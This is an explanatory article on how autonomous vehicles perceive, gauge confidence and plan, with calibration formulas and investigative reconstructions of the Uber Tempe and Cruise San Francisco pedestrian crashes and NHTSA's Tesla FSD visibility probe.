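# Perception errors, misjudged uncertainty and missing common sense in autonomous robots

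## How a robot turns sensor readings into a decision

An autonomous robot chooses and carries out its own movements without a person steering it from moment to moment. Examples include driverless taxis, many warehouse vehicles, and some household machines and weapons. Software compiles a description of the robot's surroundings from cameras and other sensors many times a second, and the robot acts on that description. The description can be wrong, and so can the robot's estimate of how reliable it is. Even an accurate description is not enough to determine what the robot should do, because engineers write rules for the situations they foresee, and robots also meet unforeseen ones in streets and homes. People handle most of these with common sense, their everyday knowledge of objects, people and customs. Researchers do not yet know how much common sense a robot can have, or in what form.

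Much of the public evidence comes from cars, since authorities investigate their crashes and oversee their recalls. An automated driving system (ADS) is hardware and software that does the whole driving task without a human driver, within set conditions. The classical design, called a modular architecture, is a chain of separate programs. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) divides this chain into sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control. Perception turns sensor readings into a list of objects with types, positions and speeds. Two of its steps, classification and tracking, matter separately here.

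### From the kerb to the brakes

A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres per second and, braking at 7 m/s², needs about 14 metres to stop. If a person steps off the kerb 30 metres ahead, that leaves about 16 metres, a little over one second of travel, for every step between light reaching the camera and the brakes taking hold.

A robot first senses its surroundings. Cameras record colour and texture, lidar measures distance and three-dimensional shape by timing laser reflections, and radar measures range and speed even in bad weather. Each sensor misses something. For example, a camera image doesn't measure depth directly, and a lidar scan has no colour. Software therefore combines their readings, usually losing more detail in the process. *MOJITO* (2026), a paper on a driving model that joins perception and planning, criticises the common practice of flattening lidar's three-dimensional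 points into a top-down image, because this discards fine geometry, which may include the lean of a person at the kerb who is about to move.

In classification, a neural network finds the region that contains the person and assigns it a type, usually outputting a box and a label. Kapse points out that this step discards the surrounding scene, which later stages could have used. The entry "pedestrian, 30 metres ahead, right-hand side" leaves out the bus that has just pulled in and the phone in the person's hand. Situation recognition means working out what is going on, such as passengers hurrying from a bus across a road, and a list of objects does not provide this even if every entry is accurate.

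A tracker then links the boxes from one frame to the next. If the person's box moves 14 centimetres in a tenth of a second, the tracker infers a speed of 1.4 metres per second, an ordinary walking pace. It passes on a short record of position, speed and direction, but not the pixels. If the matching fails and the tracker opens a new record, it briefly has no earlier position from which to calculate the person's speed. *To New Beginnings* (2025), a survey of perception software, finds that Autoware and Apollo, two widely used driving platforms, handle detection, tracking and prediction in separate submodules. According to *Li-ViP3D++* (2026), such modules often pass on only selected quantities such as position, velocity and acceleration.

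Prediction extends each track into the future. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) puts the horizon at several seconds. The car in the example would reach the person's position in 2.2 seconds, and by then the person will be 3 metres into the road if they keep walking. They may also stop or step back, so many predictors output several possible paths, each with a probability and a spread that is wider when the forecast is less precise.

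The planner chooses the robot's next movement using the output of perception and prediction. *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner for driving among other vehicles. It draws an ellipse around each predicted position of another vehicle, sized to contain that vehicle with a chosen probability. It then enlarges the ellipse by the dimensions of both vehicles and keeps its own car outside it. The car therefore stays farther away when the forecast is more uncertain, but can pass too close if the forecast's spread is too small. From the remaining movements, the planner selects the one with the lowest total penalty for leaving a reference path, departing from reference speeds and making abrupt changes. Other planners also penalize collision risk, so the car can brake for a person who is probably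 not there, because a needless stop is much less harmful than a death.

Shah and colleagues also tested the effect of giving a predictor information about uncertainty in an object's type, which most predictors ignore. They compared two predictors that share the same core. Trajectron++ receives only an object's position and motion, while HAICU also receives the probabilities of its possible types. On data that contain those probabilities, the best of HAICU's five forecasts missed the true path by an average of 0.63 metres over three seconds, compared with 0.72 metres for Trajectron++. In one example scene, the planner swerved hard to avoid Trajectron++'s badly calibrated forecasts but kept its lane with HAICU's. The evidence on driving is weaker than the evidence on forecasting because nuPlan, the benchmark they used to test the planner, has no type probabilities for HAICU to use.

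Control is the last stage. *A Survey on Deep Multi-Task Learning in Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes it as converting the planned path into steering, throttle and braking through feedback controllers, which measure how far the car is from the plan and correct the difference. The controller receives only a path and a speed for each moment along it, with no information about the person, so it will follow the plan even if the plan is bad.

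A chain like this helps crash investigators because each stage leaves an output they can read. Its weakness is that an error in one stage carries through to the later ones. In Kapse's example, a misread traffic light leads to a wrong path and potentially to a collision, even though prediction, planning and control all worked as designed.

Newer end-to-end designs train a single network, or several joined ones, to go from sensor data to a path. One drawback, according to Kapse, is that engineers struggle to find the source of an error. Deployed cars combine this approach with the older chain of separate steps. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), a company post by the robotaxi operator Waymo, describes a system whose parts exchange conventional objects and road maps as well as embeddings, which are long lists of numbers whose meaning arises in training. A separate onboard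 layer checks each path before the car follows it. The system also contains a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text, for scenes that geometry does not explain. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is on fire beside a lane, and the model can prompt a detour even though the lane is clear. The post gives no figure for how often that works.

Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* argues that the popular contrast between Waymo's handwritten rules and Tesla's learned driving is greatly exaggerated. It also reports that Waymo's researchers found that EMMA, their experimental model that goes straight from camera data to a path, had poor spatial reasoning and needed a lot of computing power. The stages are therefore still useful for describing systems that no longer keep them strictly separate.

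### How a classifier arrives at a confidence

A classifier works from a list of types that its designers fixed before training, for example pedestrian, cyclist and vehicle. For each object the network computes one raw score per type. A function called softmax turns those scores into numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the raw score for type i, pᵢ is the number softmax produces from it, and the sum runs over every type on the list. The type with the largest pᵢ becomes the label, and that pᵢ becomes the confidence, the number between 0 and 1 that a model attaches to its own output. With raw scores of 2.0 for pedestrian, 1.0 for cyclist and 0.1 for vehicle, softmax gives 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10, and the robot records the object as a pedestrian with confidence 0.66.

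Because the numbers must add up to 1, the network has to divide all of its confidence among the types on its list. It will label a loose horse or a fallen mattress as a pedestrian, a cyclist or a vehicle. Its confidence won't necessarily be low, because softmax depends only on the differences between raw scores. Scores of −4.0, −5.0 and −5.9 might reflect a poor match with every type, but they again give 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10, so the output doesn't show how weak the match was.

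One partial remedy is to add a type called "other", but the network learns that type from examples too, and no set of examples covers everything that isn't a pedestrian, cyclist or vehicle. Another is to use a detector that computes a separate number for each type, without requiring the numbers to sum to 1. Such a detector can give every type a low number, and the engineers must then decide what the planner does with an object whose location is known but whose type isn't.

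### Two sources of doubt

Researchers classify uncertainty by its source. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or chance in the world. *Uncertainty in autonomous systems, part 1*, an explanatory article from the German research institute Fraunhofer, includes unpredictable human behaviour in this category. For example, a person at the kerb may walk or wait. More recordings of people in that situation would help a robot estimate the probability of each, but it still couldn't be certain what this person will do.

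Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned. Manchingal (2025), in *Epistemic Deep Learning*, traces it to limited, biased or incomplete training data. If the person is wearing a bulky carnival costume and the training images show nobody dressed that way, the classifier's uncertainty is epistemic, and training it on pictures of people in costume would reduce it.

Uncertainty from gaps in the training data and uncertainty from chance call for different responses. Collecting more data helps a car recognize people in costumes, but when it cannot predict what a person will choose to do, about all it can do is leave extra room. A single softmax output does not distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty. Scores of 0.5 for pedestrian and 0.5 for cyclist can mean that the image is blurred or that the network was not trained on anything similar. The distinction also depends on the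 equipment, since a sharper camera lets the model learn some of what had looked like chance.

### Checking confidence against results

A planner can use a perception network's confidence score only if the score falls when the network's answers become unreliable. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, gave the example of a self-driving car whose camera network cannot confidently tell whether an obstacle is present. The car should then rely more on its other sensors for braking.

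Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and actual frequency. A model has perfect calibration if, for every p between 0 and 1,

P(correct | stated confidence = p) = p

Of all the outputs with confidence 0.9, then, 90% are right. No one can check this condition exactly, because confidence varies continuously and any test has finitely many cases. Guo and colleagues therefore sort the test cases into bins of similar confidence and compute the expected calibration error (ECE), a measure they take from earlier work:

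ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Bₘ is the m-th bin, |Bₘ| is the number of cases in it and n is the number of cases in all. acc(Bₘ) is the share of the bin's cases that the model got right, and conf(Bₘ) is the bin's average confidence. Imagine 200 detections. The model assigned 0.9 to 100 of them and was right on 70, and it assigned 0.6 to the other 100 and was right on 60. Then

ECE = (100/200) × |0.70 − 0.90| + (100/200) × |0.60 − 0.60| = 0.10 + 0 = 0.10

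An ECE of 0.10 means that confidence and accuracy differ by ten percentage points on average. In this example, the whole difference comes from the detections at 0.9, where a planner is most likely to act without allowing for error. The average doesn't show this, or whether the model is overconfident or underconfident. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues suggest also checking the worst bin, which has a gap of 0.20 here.

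Calibration is measured over a set of outputs, so a calibrated confidence score can still be wrong for a particular group. Suppose that half the detections with a confidence of 0.9 are adults and half are children, and that the label is right for 99% of the adults and 81% of the children. Together, these detections are right 90% of the time and perfectly calibrated, but a planner that relies on the 0.9 score will take too much risk around children. A well-calibrated model can also be useless. If half of all images contain a pedestrian, a model that gives a pedestrian probability of 0.5 for every image is well calibrated, but its output doesn't help the planner distinguish images with pedestrians from those without.

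In 2017 Guo and colleagues found that the confidence of a 110-layer image classifier far exceeded its accuracy, while that of a much older 5-layer design did not. Their repair, temperature scaling, divides all raw scores by one number before softmax. Dividing the scores in the earlier example by 2 lowers the confidence in "pedestrian" from 0.66 to 0.50 without changing the ranking of the types. Engineers choose the divisor using data held out from training. The finding about large networks has not held in every case. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) repeated the measurements on newer families of network, and *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) summarises its result as showing that vision transformers, a newer type of image network, are inherently better calibrated than the older convolutional type.

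Tao and colleagues raise a different problem: calling a label "correct" assumes there is one right answer. When people labelling images disagree, as they may over a dim, distant figure, the standard practice is to keep the majority's label and discard the disagreement. The researchers built an artificial data set with a cluster of cases that 70% of labellers would put in one class and 30% in another. Temperature scaling made the model more certain about cases on which people disagree. It reduced the calibration error against the majority labels, which is the usual measure, from 3.25% to 1.11%, but raised the error against the actual mixture of opinions from 6.26% to 9.64%.

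### The conditions a system is built for

All of these measurements apply only if the robot meets cases like those in the test. Guo and colleagues explicitly assume that training, validation and test data come from the same distribution. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in a model's training data and those it meets in use. Tao and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which several popular ways of estimating uncertainty became much less well calibrated under distribution shift. Neural networks often still produce high confidence scores in unfamiliar conditions.

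Manufacturers limit the problem by restricting a system to an operational design domain, the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which it is approved to operate. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, instead defines the domain as the conditions in which a system is specifically designed to function. It takes that definition from SAE J3016, a widely used standard for driving automation. A glossary page, *operational design domain*, gives the example of a feature that drives only in slow traffic and fair weather, on access-controlled freeways with good lane markings.

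Regulators have begun to require manufacturers to describe the domain in which an automated driving system will operate. In June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for these systems, which must drive at least as well as a competent human, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Under the draft rules, a manufacturer must describe the domain's geographic limits, road types and speed limits, weather and lighting, and the other road users the system will encounter, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

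A car can encounter distribution shift while staying inside its operational design domain. The domain is a written list of broad conditions, whereas the training distribution is whatever the data happened to contain. A person in a carnival costume on a dry city street at noon fits the listed conditions but may be unlike anyone in the training data. Fraunhofer mentions regional variations in road markings, which can trouble a perception system even on an approved type of road. A system can recognise nightfall or the edge of its map and stop, but it has no comparable signal for an object that its designers never thought to include in the data.

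### Four kinds of fault

When a robot does the wrong thing, the cause may lie in what it perceived, how certain it was, the rule it followed or what it was able to take into account. Any of these faults can harm the person at the kerb. Fraunhofer's article supports looking beyond the sensors, because it locates uncertainty in a system's environment, models, functions and goals. It adds that engineers who misunderstand the environment will write the wrong requirements long before the system runs.

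When a robot misperceives its surroundings, its object list is wrong. For example, a self-driving car's classifier labels a person as a signpost, the predictor forecasts that the signpost will stay put, and the car does not slow down. With a correct list, the car would have slowed down.

A robot misjudges its certainty when the confidence score attached to a label doesn't match how often such labels are correct. In low sun, for example, a car's classifier may well mislabel a person as a signpost. If the label has a confidence of 0.55, the planner can slow the car and wait for a better view. If the same label has a confidence of 0.98, in conditions where such labels are right only 60% of the time, the planner gets no signal to slow down and the car loses its chance to recover from the error.

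A robot can perceive a scene correctly, with appropriate confidence, and still act wrongly because its rule does not fit the situation. Suppose a self-driving car has a green light and correctly detects a pedestrian standing clear of its lane, but the pedestrian is a police officer holding up a hand to stop traffic. A car following the rule "proceed on green if the lane is clear" would drive on, even though the rule was sound for every case its writers had in mind. They could add an exception for police officers, but other cases would still be missing because nobody can list every condition under which a rule holds. Researchers call this the qualification problem.

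The remaining fault is that a robot may have no way to weigh what matters. Even a well-made system can have this fault, as the planner of Shah and colleagues shows. It applies the same chosen probability of avoiding a collision to every neighbouring vehicle, and its cost function concerns the reference path, the reference speeds and smoothness. None of these terms distinguishes an ambulance carrying a patient from an empty van, so if the car must leave one of them less room, the choice will depend on geometry and comfort. Better sensors or calibration would not help, because the planner has no quantity that could represent the difference. Someone would first have to decide how much more clearance an ambulance should get, which is a question of values that engineers cannot settle by measurement.

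## Two collisions in which a self-driving car misjudged a person

Investigators have reconstructed two collisions in enough detail to show what a self-driving car's software did from one fraction of a second to the next. In Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, an Uber test car detected a woman 5.6 seconds before it hit and killed her, but its software never labelled her a pedestrian. In San Francisco in 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi hit a woman whom another car had thrown into its path, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath. Uber rewrote the relevant software within months, and Cruise has since closed.

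### Tempe, March 2018

The Uber car was a Volvo XC90 fitted with an automated driving system that the company's Advanced Technologies Group was still developing. Shortly before 10 p.m. on 18 March, it was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test loop, driving in the right-hand lane at about 45 mph (72 km/h), the speed limit. A 49-year-old woman was crossing the road from the left, pushing a bicycle. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet (116 metres) further on. The road was dry and lit by street lamps. An operator sat behind the wheel and was supposed to take over if necessary.

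The car carried a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras, and the system recorded no fault in any of them. Uber gave its recordings to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* uses these recordings to reconstruct the last seconds before the collision, and the agency's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives more exact speeds.

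| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (from radar) | None, outside the car's path | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (from lidar, as are all later labels) | Stationary, outside the car's path | None |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary, outside the car's path | None |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
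| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane | None |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, outside the car's path | None |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her to the right |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path | Steering plan no longer works; system holds back braking for one second |
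| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | | Operator takes the wheel, which switches the system off |

The car slowed slightly before the final second because it was approaching a junction where its route turned right, not because of the woman. The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

### How a new label erased her movement

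Uber's software could label a detected object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or other. It then gave the object a goal, meaning the movement typical of that type. For example, a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane normally got the goal of travelling along that lane with the traffic. The software combined the goal with the object's tracking history, the list of places where it had detected the object, to forecast several possible paths.

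If the label changed, the software stopped using the object's history and had no velocity for it. An object labelled "other" also had no goal, and the software treated it as stationary. It counted such an object as a possible obstacle only if the object stood directly in the car's path.

A simplified calculation shows the effect. The NTSB places the woman roughly in the middle of the two left-turn lanes at first detection. Going by the lane widths in its final report, she then had about 9 metres to walk to the point of impact, which gives a speed of about 1.6 metres per second. A tracker that kept two positions a tenth of a second apart would find

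sideways speed = 0.16 m / 0.1 s = 1.6 m/s

At 2.6 seconds before impact, it could then forecast how far she would walk before the car arrived:

1.6 m/s × 2.6 s ≈ 4.2 m

She was about 4.2 metres to the left of the point of impact at that moment, so the forecast would have put her in front of the car. But at that same moment the software changed her label to "bicycle" and dropped her earlier positions. With no velocity to use, it forecast

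0 m/s × 2.6 s = 0 m

On that forecast she would stay in the middle of the next lane while the car drove past.

The software also made wrong forecasts when it did have a history to use. A tenth of a second later the label was still "bicycle", so the software had a short history and forecast that she would move, but along the left lane with the traffic, as bicycles usually do. It had made a similar error at 3.9 seconds, when she had kept the label "vehicle". None of the forecasts in the NTSB's timeline showed her moving straight across the road, as she actually was.

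Labelling the woman in Tempe a pedestrian might have helped, but only partly. This version of the software gave pedestrians no explicit goal unless they were near a crosswalk, and the NTSB states that the design did not account for jaywalking pedestrians. The system could still forecast a person's path from their observed velocity if it labelled them a pedestrian continuously, but it never gave the woman that label.

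A human driver who couldn't identify the object ahead would still have seen it crossing the road, since its past movement doesn't depend on its label. The changing labels were also a sign of uncertainty, and a more cautious design could have slowed the car in response. The NTSB's timeline doesn't include the confidence attached to each label, so it can't be used to determine whether the classifier was badly calibrated. It does show that each change of label before the last 1.5 seconds produced a forecast that gave the car no reason to brake.

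### The second without braking

The car could still have stopped when the software first classified her as a bicycle. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and jerk, the rate at which braking builds up, to 5 m/s³, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach the maximum braking allowed. Within those limits, it needed about 42 metres to stop from 44.6 mph, ignoring any delay in the brakes. Based on the recorded speeds, it was then about 50 metres from the point of impact.

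The car was about 22 metres from the pedestrian 1.2 seconds before impact, and no braking within the system's limits could prevent the collision. Uber's software classed this as an emergency and began what the company called action suppression. It held back planned braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber told investigators that it had added the delay because it was worried about false alarms making the car brake or swerve violently when it didn't need to. The system did not alert the operator when the delay began.

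After the delay, the software checked whether braking within its limits could still prevent a collision. If so, it would brake up to the limit. If not, it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually, because it was not designed to brake hard just to make an unavoidable impact less severe.

The delay made only a small difference to the impact speed because the jerk limit was so low. If the car had started braking at 1.2 seconds under that limit, it would have hit her at about 35 mph instead of 39. If it had started braking at the same moment under the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted later, it would have hit her at about 23 mph. Both estimates again ignore delay in the brakes.

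Uber's system switched off the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking whenever it was driving the car. Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequency and could have interfered with each other, and the brakes had no way to rank competing commands from the two systems. The NTSB concluded that Uber had removed a layer of protection without fully replacing it.

### Cause and repair in Tempe

According to her phone records, the operator was streaming a television show. She looked down about 6 seconds before the crash and looked up about 1 second before. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It judged that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or lessen the impact.

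The contributing factors named by the NTSB included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and lack of measures against automation complacency, people's tendency to stop checking a machine that usually works. The NTSB traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also found that the pedestrian contributed by crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and that the Arizona transport department contributed by overseeing testing insufficiently. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had cut safety drivers to one per car less than five months before the crash, and that its testing unit had no separate safety division.

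Putting the operator first makes sense if one accepts that a test system will fail and that a person is there to catch the failures. But Uber's design made that job harder by relying on her to act during the second in which the software held back the brakes, without alerting her when that second began. The NTSB separately found that Uber had not adequately managed the risk from its system's limitations, including the system's inability to classify this pedestrian and predict her path. The fleet's record gave little warning, since 33 of its 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode involved another vehicle hitting Uber's.

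Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. It resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. By then, the software kept an object's earlier positions even if its label changed. Uber had also removed action suppression, and the car could brake hard to soften a collision it couldn't prevent. Uber moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. It also put a second operator back in the car and began monitoring operators' attention in real time.

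The NTSB asked Uber to estimate what these changes would have done, so Uber ran the recorded sensor data through its September 2018 software. Uber reported that the new version labelled the woman a pedestrian 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, and predicted that she would cross the car's path. Controlled braking would have begun more than 4 seconds before the original time of impact. By the stopping distances above, that would have been early enough for the car to stop before reaching her.

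The NTSB reports the simulation result as a statement from Uber, whose engineers already knew the scene they were testing. The new software contained unpublished changes as well as the published ones, so the simulation can't show which changes produced the result. It also doesn't show how often the new software would brake unnecessarily at 45 mph. Uber told investigators that false alarms had not increased, but it was then testing at speeds up to 25 mph.

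### San Francisco, October 2023

Cruise, a company majority-owned by General Motors, ran a driverless taxi service in San Francisco. At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, one of its cars, with nobody aboard, was driving through a junction next to a human-driven Nissan. A woman had entered the crosswalk on the far side against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph. She went over its bonnet and roof and landed in front of the Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled.

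Cruise (2024) published the main account of what followed, a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel with a technical annex by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Cruise hired both firms, and the public version of the annex is heavily redacted. Koopman (2024), a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, combined the timelines from the report and the annex in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*. He had no outside funding for the work, and he recommends assuming that both documents present Cruise as favourably as possible.

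The Cruise car's perception worked well until the Nissan hit the woman. By then the Cruise car had tracked her, correctly labelled as a pedestrian, for about 35 seconds. At 4.8 seconds before the Cruise car also hit her, its forecasts for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them. But the planner compared each forecast only with its own car's path and didn't check whether the two might hit each other, so the possible collision one lane away had no effect on the car's speed.

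Within a second of the Nissan hitting the pedestrian, the Cruise car's tracking of her became intermittent as she tumbled. The software last labelled her correctly 0.3 seconds before the car hit her. The car then braked and steered because it detected that the space ahead was occupied, though it had no accurate track of what was there. The commands came 0.25 seconds before contact and reduced the speed only from 19.1 to 18.6 mph.

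Exponent calculated that the car would have avoided the woman completely if its software had commanded braking 0.78 seconds before contact. She landed in the lane at roughly that moment, so a car that waited for her to land would have had no time to process what it detected. Exponent also concluded that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. That is hard to reconcile with its calculation, because the Nissan hit her about 2.1 seconds before the car needed to start braking.

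Exponent's comparison with people is more convincing. Exponent cites research in which drivers took 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, and it estimates another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds for braking. A reasonable driver would therefore probably have hit the woman too. Koopman applies a stricter standard, partly because the industry promises reactions faster than a human's. He also points out that the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was crossing its lane, because a learned model predicted that she would be gone in time. California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

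### How a front impact became a pullover

A separate program, the collision detection subsystem, determined whether the car pulled out of traffic or stayed put after an impact. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), a filing with the federal road safety regulator, the program based this choice on who or what was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed.

Exponent traced the failure to how the program located the impact. After detecting a collision, the program looked up where the tracked objects had been just before. The woman was by then so close that the car's body hid most of her from the lidar sensors, which detected only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The resulting track put her beside the car, although she was in front of it, so the program recorded a side impact.

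When the program rated an impact as less severe, it called for a stop in the outermost lane instead of an emergency stop. The car's left front wheel ran over the woman 0.23 seconds after contact, and the car stopped at 1.78 seconds. It was already in the outermost lane, so the manoeuvre should have been complete, but the map mislabelled the edge of that lane, and the software rejected the position as a place to stop. At 1.83 seconds the car moved off again and dragged the woman about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph.

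A better classifier would not have prevented the second movement. The program treated any object that wasn't a motor vehicle or something similarly large as a vulnerable road user, the same category as a pedestrian, so Exponent ruled out the unstable label as a cause. The program applied the right level of caution but misjudged where the person was.

The car also had later evidence that someone was underneath. A wide-angle camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but neither classified nor tracked them, and it never registered a person under the car. Her body resisted the car's motion enough to trigger traction control at 3.8 seconds. At 5.8 seconds, a mismatch in the wheels' rotation put the car into a degraded state, a mode meant for malfunctions, and it came to rest at 8.8 seconds. Without the wheel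 readings, according to Koopman, the car might have gone on dragging her for up to 100 feet.

### Why the usual fallback did harm

Pulling over is a fallback manoeuvre that an automated driving system performs when it shouldn't continue its trip. The aim is a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Pulling over is usually sensible after a minor collision with another car, because a vehicle stopped in traffic may cause a second collision or block an ambulance.

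Moving the car after a collision helps only if the space it will move through, including the space beneath it, is empty. After a side impact, an injured person is likely to be next to the car, and it may be able to pull forward without touching them. After a front impact, the person may be ahead of the wheels or under the floor. Moving can then cause terrible injuries, while staying still causes some delay to traffic. The program used the side of the impact to judge where the person was, so when it got the side wrong, a manoeuvre meant to protect people caused harm.

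The difference in harm also means that the car shouldn't need to be sure someone is underneath before it stays put. Suppose that dragging a person is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for a few minutes. If p is the probability that someone is under the car, pulling over is better only if

p × 1,000 < (1 − p) × 1

which requires p to be below about 0.1%. The ratio is only illustrative, but the probability can't have been that low just after the car had hit and driven over something it treated as a possible person. As Exponent describes it, the program settled on one impact location and selected the response that went with it.

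If the car had stayed still after the impact, a human might have intervened. Cruise used remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere gives information or advice to a driverless vehicle that still drives itself. Its remote staff connected within 5 seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over. One of them later recalled seeing the pedestrian thrown onto the bonnet and hearing the bumps. Koopman notes that the car had stood still for only about a twentieth of a second, and argues that it should have waited for help. He suggests that criticism of earlier Cruise cars for blocking streets could have encouraged a design that moved off so quickly. Exponent accepted that an attentive human driver would have noticed some kind of impact and investigated before driving on.

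### What Cruise changed

Cruise recalled the collision detection software in all 950 of its driverless systems. It said the software could make a car pull over after colliding with a pedestrian who was low on the ground in its path. Cruise also said a software update would have kept the car stationary on 2 October. It had installed the update in its supervised test fleet and promised to install it in the driverless cars before they returned to service.

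Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) used past driving data and simulations to estimate that, with the old software, a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise's cars had driven a little over 5 million miles in all. If the estimate was right, the chance of at least one such collision over that distance was between about 5% and 39%, so the crash doesn't refute the estimate, though one event is too little to confirm it.

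The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had opened its inquiry to find out whether Cruise's cars took enough care around pedestrians in general. It found five collisions with pedestrians in Cruise's data, three of which caused injuries. The recall, however, covered only what the car did after a collision. It listed no change to the planner, which had ignored the likely collision in the next lane. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) closed the inquiry in January 2025, citing the recall and the end of Cruise's operations. The update was therefore never tested in driverless service.

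California had suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. Cruise said the state's reasons included the company's failure to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. The chief executive resigned, nine executives lost their jobs and the company laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Koopman says the poor disclosure, more than the collision itself, was arguably the main reason the service had to shut down.

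### Before the impact and after it

In Tempe, Uber's software misjudged where a visible woman was going while the car still had room to stop. The more avoidable error in San Francisco came after the impact, when Cruise's software misjudged where a hidden pedestrian was. Both systems had useful earlier information but failed to keep using it. Uber's discarded the woman's previous positions because it had reclassified her. Cruise's had tracked the pedestrian until another car struck her a few feet away, but when her track broke up, it did not account for her still being nearby. Young children learn that things continue to exist when out of sight, and drivers rely on that knowledge when a ball or a child disappears behind a parked car.

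Both companies had also programmed their cars to deal with more common problems. Uber held back the brakes because false alarms could cause violent manoeuvres, and Cruise's cars moved aside after many collisions to reduce disruption as well as danger. These aims were reasonable, since a car that constantly brakes for nothing or blocks ambulances is also dangerous. But each response applied in full even when the software's picture of the scene was least reliable. In Tempe the label had just changed again, and in San Francisco the tracking had been failing for two seconds.

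Uber's fix was more general than Cruise's, because keeping an object's history helps with anything that is hard to classify, such as a person with a bicycle or a mattress blowing across the road. Cruise described only the behaviour its update corrected, so outsiders can't tell whether the update would have handled, for example, a cyclist caught under the rear of the car.

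## Driver-assistance cameras that did not report being blinded

Uber's test cars and Cruise's taxis carried lidar as well as cameras, and in both crashes a sensor had detected the person. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, relies on cameras alone, so when low sun, fog or dust hides the road, no other sensor can detect what they miss. FSD steers, accelerates and brakes, but it is a driver-assistance system, so a human must watch the road throughout and take over when necessary. Separate software, called the degradation detection system, is supposed to detect when the cameras' view is too poor and warn the driver. NHTSA has been investigating since October 2024 whether it does.

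### Nine crashes in poor visibility

NHTSA opened the investigation as a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, in response to four crash reports. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, the last stage before the agency closes a case or presses for a recall. The opening form, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), lists about 3.2 million cars and nine crashes, with one person injured and one killed. The person killed was a pedestrian struck by a 2021 Model Y with FSD engaged, according to CarComplaints.com's *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*.

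In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until just before impact. In its answers to the agency, Tesla reported further crashes in similar surroundings where the alerts also came late or not at all. In each of those, FSD lost track of a vehicle in its path or never detected it.

A late warning is of little use at high speed. At 65 mph a car covers 29 metres per second. A driver who takes 2.5 seconds to respond, in the middle of the range Exponent cited for the San Francisco crash, travels 73 metres before braking and another 60 metres while braking at 7 m/s². To stop short of a stationary car, the driver therefore needs the warning about 133 metres away, a distance the car would cover in 4.6 seconds at its original speed.

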